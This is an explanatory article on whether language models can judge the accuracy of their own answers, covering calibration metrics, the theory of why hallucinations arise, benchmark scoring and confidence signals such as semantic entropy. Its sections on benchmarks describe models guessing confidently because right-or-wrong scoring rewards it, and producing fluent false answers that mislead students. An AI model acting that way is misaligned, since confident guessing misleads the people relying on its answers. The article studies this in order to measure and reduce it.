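# Whether language models can judge the accuracy of answers, and why fluent errors mislead students

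## How a model answers, and how its confidence is scored

Large language models are computer programs that generate text and power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look up facts, get explanations and do homework. Many of the answers are right, but some are hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact and written as fluently as the right answers. Researchers ask how well a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and educators ask what happens to students who can't tell them apart. Both questions depend on how a model produces an answer and what makes a confidence figure good.

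### From question to answer

Strictly speaking, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates how a model answers with the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The software first places the question after a block of standing instructions that the user does not see. It cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network takes in those lists and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Charles" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes very likely. The process repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

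Most systems draw each word at random in proportion to its probability, because always taking the most probable word would produce repetitive text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which uses a toy vocabulary of four words, the fragment "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Systems often sharpen such probabilities before drawing a word, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Changing the temperature does not alter the network or anything it learned in training.

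Training leaves a great deal of information in the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), but no step in this loop looks up an entry on Darwin or compares the finished sentence with a source. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of a much rarer fact, the US television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* made its debut. The network outputs a distribution for that question too, and the program draws from it by the same steps that produced "Charles Darwin", so the answer may well name a station. "I don't know" is another possible continuation, and the model abstains (declines to answer) only if the program draws those words.

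A model with a search tool can generate a search command. The surrounding software runs the search and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues predicting tokens from the text that now includes the result. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example in which a model has to find out what, besides the Apple Remote, controls the program that the remote was designed for. One search turns up the program's name, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page with that title, but a search for "Front Row (software)" does, and the model gets the answer, keyboard function keys. The model now has a source, but it still chooses to search, writes the query and uses the result by predicting tokens. Without a tool, the model's information ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting training text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives a cutoff of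 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The probability of "Charles" depends on phrasing as well as on the model's confidence that Darwin wrote the book. A good answer could also begin with "The", which lowers the probability of "Charles" without indicating any doubt about the author. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", two wordings that split the probability of a single answer. They avoided it by using multiple-choice questions, where one letter stands for each option.

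Developers set the parameters in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network predicts each successive token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token, so it is about 0.36 if p was 0.7 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. It depends on what the text's author wrote, whether or not that was true. In post-training, developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models, and then on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and reward a correct one. Ranking rewards the response the judge preferred, which may be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred response includes the false claim that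 Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

### Producing, rating and verifying

When people ask whether a model "knows" something, they may have any of three tasks in mind: producing an answer, estimating the probability that an answer is correct, or verifying an answer. Verifying means deciding whether an existing answer is correct, whoever wrote it.

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used two separate measures of a model's confidence. For the first, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with a proposed answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). They also trained models to output a second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", from the question alone. P(IK) can still be informative, since a question about an obscure television series deserves a lower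 value than one about Darwin. But because it is based only on the question, it cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, while P(True) might. In this set-up, the models could not tell their own text from text someone else had supplied, so they checked both kinds of answer in the same way.

A test of whether a model can judge answers can be mistaken for a test of whether it can produce them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from the HaluEval collection, half of them with deliberately false answers, and asked models only how confident they were that each given answer was correct. "Accuracy" on this test is about 52% for every model because it is the share of supplied answers that are true among the pairs left after cleaning. It does not measure whether a model could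 have answered the questions itself.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares three ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer. The first is to ask the model to state a probability after it has answered. The second is to ask it whether the answer is true, then divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". The third is to ask the same question 16 times and count how many responses agree with the answer. If 12 do, the confidence is 0.75. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer, but the same scoring rules apply to all three. The rules require only a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a mark of right or wrong.

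### Calibration, ECE and overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence p:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

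No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the share of right answers (acc) with the average confidence (conf). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by how many of the n answers fall into each of the M bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

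Because the formula takes absolute values, it hides the direction of the error. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence as well, which is average confidence minus average accuracy over the whole set:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{conf} - \text{acc}$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those are right.

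| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Average confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 and accuracy is 69 out of 100, so overconfidence is also 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09. The two figures match only because the model isn't underconfident in either group.

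If 33 of the 40 lower-confidence answers are right instead of 24, accuracy in that group is 0.825, well above the 0.60 confidence attached to it. Overall accuracy rises to 0.78, the same as average confidence, so overconfidence falls to zero. But the ECE doubles, to 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.18. A model can thus show no overconfidence on average even when the confidence attached to all of its answers is badly wrong.

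A weakness of the ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. In this altered example, putting all 100 answers in a single bin would give an ECE of 0 instead of 0.18. Research groups choose their bins differently. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an extra bin for a confidence of exactly 1. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Matta and colleagues use twenty equal intervals and square the gaps before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight. Small differences between papers in reported calibration error therefore probably mean little.

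### Why calibration is not enough

A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE and overconfidence are both zero. But its confidence scores don't help anyone find its errors, because the 30 wrong answers in every hundred have the same score as the 70 right ones.

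Matta and colleagues add that calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose half the questions are about history, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 50% of the time. If the model always reports 70% confidence, it is still perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence is 20 points too high for a student who asks only about chemistry.

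Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

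In the opposite case, a model is also right 70% of the time but gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.80, or about 0.25, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1. Anyone who noticed the pattern could discard every answer below 90% and keep only correct ones. A bad scale is also fairly easy to fix with some answers of known correctness, while no rescaling can separate answers that all have the same confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers the AUROC partly for these reasons, since models' stated confidence is often poorly scaled.

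The 100-answer example falls between these extremes. It has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and another 1,059 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58, which is not far above chance.

A single number can combine both properties. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) splits it, after a 1973 result by Allan Murphy, into three parts:

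$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The reliability error is the square of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. For the 100 answers, the score is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222. A model that gave 69% confidence to every answer would score 0.2139, which is slightly lower and therefore better. The example model's two confidence levels carry some information, but its excess confidence raises the score by more than that information lowers it.

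*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this distinction through the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Psychologists who study how people judge their own performance draw much the same distinction between metacognitive bias and metacognitive sensitivity.

Even a well-calibrated model has to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and let it abstain whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still withheld about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

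A student faces a smaller version of this problem, usually with only one answer to judge. Knowing that a model is right 70% of the time helps the student decide whether to use it, but not whether to believe a particular answer. If every answer comes with the same 70% figure, the student has no basis for choosing which ones to check. A teacher can often spot a mistake from what they already know, but a student who is new to the subject mostly can't, and so depends on a signal that differs between correct and incorrect answers.

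Even a weak confidence signal helps a student choose which answers to check. In the example, a student who checked the 40 answers marked 60% would find 16 of the 31 errors, compared with about 12 if they checked 40 answers at random. They would miss the other 15 errors, which are in answers marked 90%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, note that assistants do not usually display the model's internal confidence, so people judge answers by their wording alone. In their invented example, a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.46 and writes an explanation for it that leaves the reader 95% sure the option is right.

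## Why models produce plausible errors

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every training text, while a particular person's birthday may appear once or not at all. A model can therefore write a sentence about a birthday with correct spelling and grammar but the wrong date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using the birthday of its first author, Adam Kalai. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

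Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They argue that pretraining produces errors of this kind even when every training text is true, and that most tests of language models then reward guessing, which gives developers little reason to train models not to guess. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

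### Facts seen only once

The theory grew out of an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, about arbitrary facts. No rule would let anyone work out these facts, such as what a named woman had for lunch last Tuesday and where. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model can learn how to add. Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true and states at most one arbitrary fact, and that the model generates documents without a prompt.

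Suppose 200 of 1,000 training documents each state a fact that appears nowhere else in the set. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the probability that the next item will be new as the share of items seen exactly once. By that estimate, about 20% of further documents would state a fact missing from the training set.

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, for a model that generates statements about as often as they occur in real text. Such a model can't only repeat facts from its training set, because those make up only about 80% of real text. The other 20% or so of its output must be statements it has not seen. The training text doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that 20% is hallucination.

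Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when n is large and false alternatives vastly outnumber facts. The bound also depends on a regularity assumption that all unseen statements have, on average, the same probability of being true.

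A model may well correctly reproduce facts that appear only once in its training data. The number of such facts matters because it provides an estimate of how much is missing from the data altogether.

### From generating statements to classifying them

The 2025 theory covers prompts, abstentions and errors of any kind. It compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

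Each text in a finite set of plausible texts belongs either to the valid texts V or to the errors E. A pretrained model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. The training distribution p gives no probability to E.

Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from p and half are errors drawn from E with equal chances. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this if it labels a text as valid when p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items it labels wrongly is err_iiv, for "Is-It-Valid". As Kalai and colleagues prove, every model then satisfies

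$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$$

where T is the set of texts whose model probability is above the threshold. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model and the real text produce something from T. The inequality needs only the finite set and the error-free training distribution. It doesn't depend on the type of network or on predicting one word at a time.

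The factor of 2 comes from considering the two possible labelling mistakes separately. An error that the model labels as valid appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high.

The other mistake is to label valid text as an error. Valid texts make up half the test, so the share of real text that falls below the threshold is twice the share of test items that are mislabeled this way. The share of the model's own output that falls below the threshold must be the same to within δ. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

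A question about one person's birthday illustrates the inequality. Suppose a model must answer in a fixed date format, and its training data does not include the date. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If writers who mention this birthday always give the date, the model learns to give one too, and it assigns each date a probability of 1/365. Because this is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model labels every item as an error and is wrong on the valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or about 0.995, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

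If a model has no information about which day of the year is correct, a probability of 1/365 for each date represents that uncertainty accurately. But the program then draws one date at random and prints only that date, so the reader can't see how uncertain the answer was.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality. The model departs from the training text it was meant to imitate by giving a probability of 1 to a response that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

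Pretraining should push δ towards zero, because if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts in T, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its average penalty on real text. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The charts show a related form of calibration, not δ itself.

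A second theorem brings back the facts seen once. Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

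where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, so 364 for birthdays. The third term makes the bound weak for small training sets. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The theorem also gives an upper limit. With a billion examples, some calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about 20%, so the bound can hardly be improved. Kalai and colleagues say that follow-up experiments largely support the link between hallucination, calibration and the singleton rate.

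### Objections and limits

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not eliminate these errors, since the second theorem already allows for such examples. A likely reason is that people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves. An obituary writer knows the person's date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries learns to state one.

Another limit is the earlier theory's definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, explains that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version partly removes this limit, because E can be any set of errors, including statements that are false in the ordinary sense. It still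 assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that real text, which contains falsehoods, should lead to more errors, and they note that models repeat mistakes from their training data.

The bound on facts seen once also doesn't explain many well-known hallucinations. Most books and articles appear in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain letter-counting errors the same way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first,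 spelled the word and found the single D. These explanations are plausible, but they don't follow from the bound.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is much less useful than a chatbot. Their theorem implies errors only for a model with low δ, and developers can raise δ in post-training by teaching the model to abstain. The theory of pretraining therefore can't explain why the assistants people use still hallucinate.

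### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues point to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model should answer every question, even when it is unlikely to be right. Even if a model's internal activity shows that it lacks a fact, this scoring gives developers no reason to use that signal to make the model abstain.

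A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. The nine include GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. It could give some credit for admitting uncertainty, but declining to answer might still score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination.

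Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

Kalai and colleagues also tested how a simple way of reducing errors affects scores. Each of four models from 2025 answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by taking the share of right answers and subtracting the published score that deducts one point per error.

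| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, but it avoided wrong answers on 30% of the questions. Most users would probably welcome that tradeoff, but a developer who measured only accuracy would reject it for all four models.

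This shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how much of current models' hallucination results from developers chasing such scores. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that scores influence the choice of data, algorithms and finished models throughout development, but their experiment doesn't measure this influence.

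A model that can search the web has less need to guess, but when the search fails, right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing over abstaining. Search cannot find some facts, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public.

### A penalty for errors

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

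$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. So answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but the *Nature* version has 3.) An answer that is 60% likely to be right averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. One that is 90% likely to be right averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

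| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Average score at 60% | Average score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing that each question state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks adopt this practice. If only a few specialised hallucination tests penalise errors, developers can still gain more from models that guess on all the others. An open rubric also lets one model do well at every penalty level, by guessing when there is no penalty for errors and abstaining more as the penalty rises.

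In the SimpleQA experiment, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding a check for agreement raised the scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26. Under open rubrics, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the models used it to choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had never answered, even though the instructions stated the rule. Stating a threshold therefore works only as well as a model can estimate its chance of being right, which is a reason to also train models for calibrated confidence.

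Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question. A student who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis doesn't say what a mistake would cost. The scoring also has only three outcomes, so it can't give suitable credit for an answer such as "probably 1871, but check".

### Current rates

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises errors. In the original design, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), models answer difficult questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities without a search tool. The instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't specify a numerical penalty. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content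 of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a unattempted questions, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. The net score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

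The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting rounds to the same figure. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, and its name suggests it is a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

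Fable's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 can be used to estimate how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so Fable answers about 79 − 67 = 12% of questions wrongly. It fails to give a fully correct answer to 21% of questions, so the estimate is 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Artificial Analysis doesn't state this rate in its summary of the results, but anywhere in that range, the most accurate model gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

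Readers see wrong answers less often than the 57% figure suggests. Fable answers at least 91% of the questions, so about 13% of its answers are wrong, or slightly fewer if some are partly correct. The questions are also hard and were answered without search, so the share of errors in everyday use may be quite different.

Accuracy on this test depends mostly on what a model has learned. Abstaining well depends on how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and whether it has a suitable threshold for declining to answer. More knowledge reduces the number of questions a model can't answer correctly, but doesn't by itself change whether it guesses or abstains on those that remain.

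If Fable kept its 79% accuracy and had a hallucination rate of 4%, it would be wrong on less than 1% of the questions and its net score would be about 78, without learning any new facts. This is a best case, because a real model that abstains more often also withholds some correct answers, as the consistency check did on SimpleQA.

A low hallucination rate does not prove good judgement. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but also a net score of zero. A very cautious model and one that can recognise its own errors may have the same hallucination rate, so readers need to check accuracy as well.

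Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in its main ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although most of the other tests measure different abilities. Scores still depend heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. With the inferred 12% of wrong answers, Fable would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, it would score about −29, worse than a model that never answered, unless it abstained more often when told the penalty.

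## Signals inside a model that track correctness

In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5 started with nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, but abstaining when its two answers disagreed removed far more of the wrong ones. Whether it repeated its answer therefore carried a good deal of information about whether it was right. This is evidence against the argument, which people sometimes make, that a text predictor can have no information about its own accuracy because it only computes which token is likely to come next.

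Researchers have looked for signals of correctness in token probabilities, in a model's verdict on a proposed answer, in agreement between repeated answers, and in the network's internal activity. They can compare all four using the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

### Token probability

The cheapest signal comes free with every answer. It multiplies the probabilities the network gave to the answer's tokens, each one given the question x and the tokens before it:

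$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \prod_i P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}, x)$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores because they have more tokens. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, while ten give 0.35. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the probabilities and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

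Differences in wording are harder to correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" with a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.35, "France's capital is Paris" with 0.20 and "Lyon" with 0.05. It answers Paris 95% of the time, but its most probable string has a probability of only 0.40. On a harder question, it might give the same four probabilities to four different cities. String probabilities alone therefore can't distinguish a model that has nearly settled on one answer from one that is very unsure.

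Farquhar's group at Oxford tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. A measure of uncertainty built from token sequences had an average AUROC of 0.691. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.730 for the probability of the answer, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 trivia questions. With scores like these, a right answer is rated more certain than a wrong one about seven times in ten. That is clearly better than chance but not much use for deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

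Token probabilities track correctness better on multiple-choice questions, where the wording of each answer is fixed. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their largest model was well calibrated in this format, even on questions designed around popular misconceptions. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, because the model chose that option too rarely. Its good calibration depended on having concrete options to compare. Post-training on human preferences also distorted the probabilities, although setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

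### The probability of "True" and of "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues obtained a measure called P(True) by asking a model whether a proposed answer was true. This measure also avoids that problem, because the model chooses between the same two options however the answer is worded.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested whether models could estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. The largest model had 52 billion parameters. On trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming, the answers it rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Without examples in the prompt, most ratings were near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking it to rate one of them also helped with short answers.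 For a question about the third US president, the five answers were Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The gain was smaller for programs and written-out maths solutions.

P(True) works less well on a model's own answers than on answers from elsewhere. Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A likely reason is that a model's own errors are answers it already rates as plausible. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, even with examples and alternative answers in the prompt. It seemed to improve with model size.

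P(IK), the estimate made before any answer exists, required training. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They attached an extra output to the network and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC when trained on trivia only and when trained on the first four tasks.

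| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to story completion. The last row is the fairest test of the broader training because neither version's training included word problems.

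P(IK) also changed with material in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. For maths problems, P(IK) was lower with bad hints than with good ones, but the bad hints still partly misled the predictor.

### Agreement between samples

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, a method that deals with paraphrase by comparing the meanings of answers. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one random draw to the next. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and the wrong one, G12D, on the next.

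The program first draws ten answers to the same question. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together. Finally the program computes the entropy of the groups, where P(c) is the share of probability in group c:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The standard version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version counts the answers instead, so it also works on models whose probabilities aren't available, and it performs about as well.

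Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six answers in one group, three in another and one in the last. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers that all mean the same give zero.

Ten identical wrong answers also have a semantic entropy of zero, so if a model has learned a misconception from its training text and repeats it every time, the answer will look safe. This matters especially for students, since beginners are likely to share popular misconceptions. The score also applies to the question rather than to any one answer. In the example, it is 0.90 whether the group of six or the single odd answer is right.

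Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, about 0.1 above token entropy and P(True). Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The grading included every kind of error, even the consistent ones the method can't detect, so its AUROC on confabulations alone was probably higher.

Some mistakes came from how the program grouped answers by meaning. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

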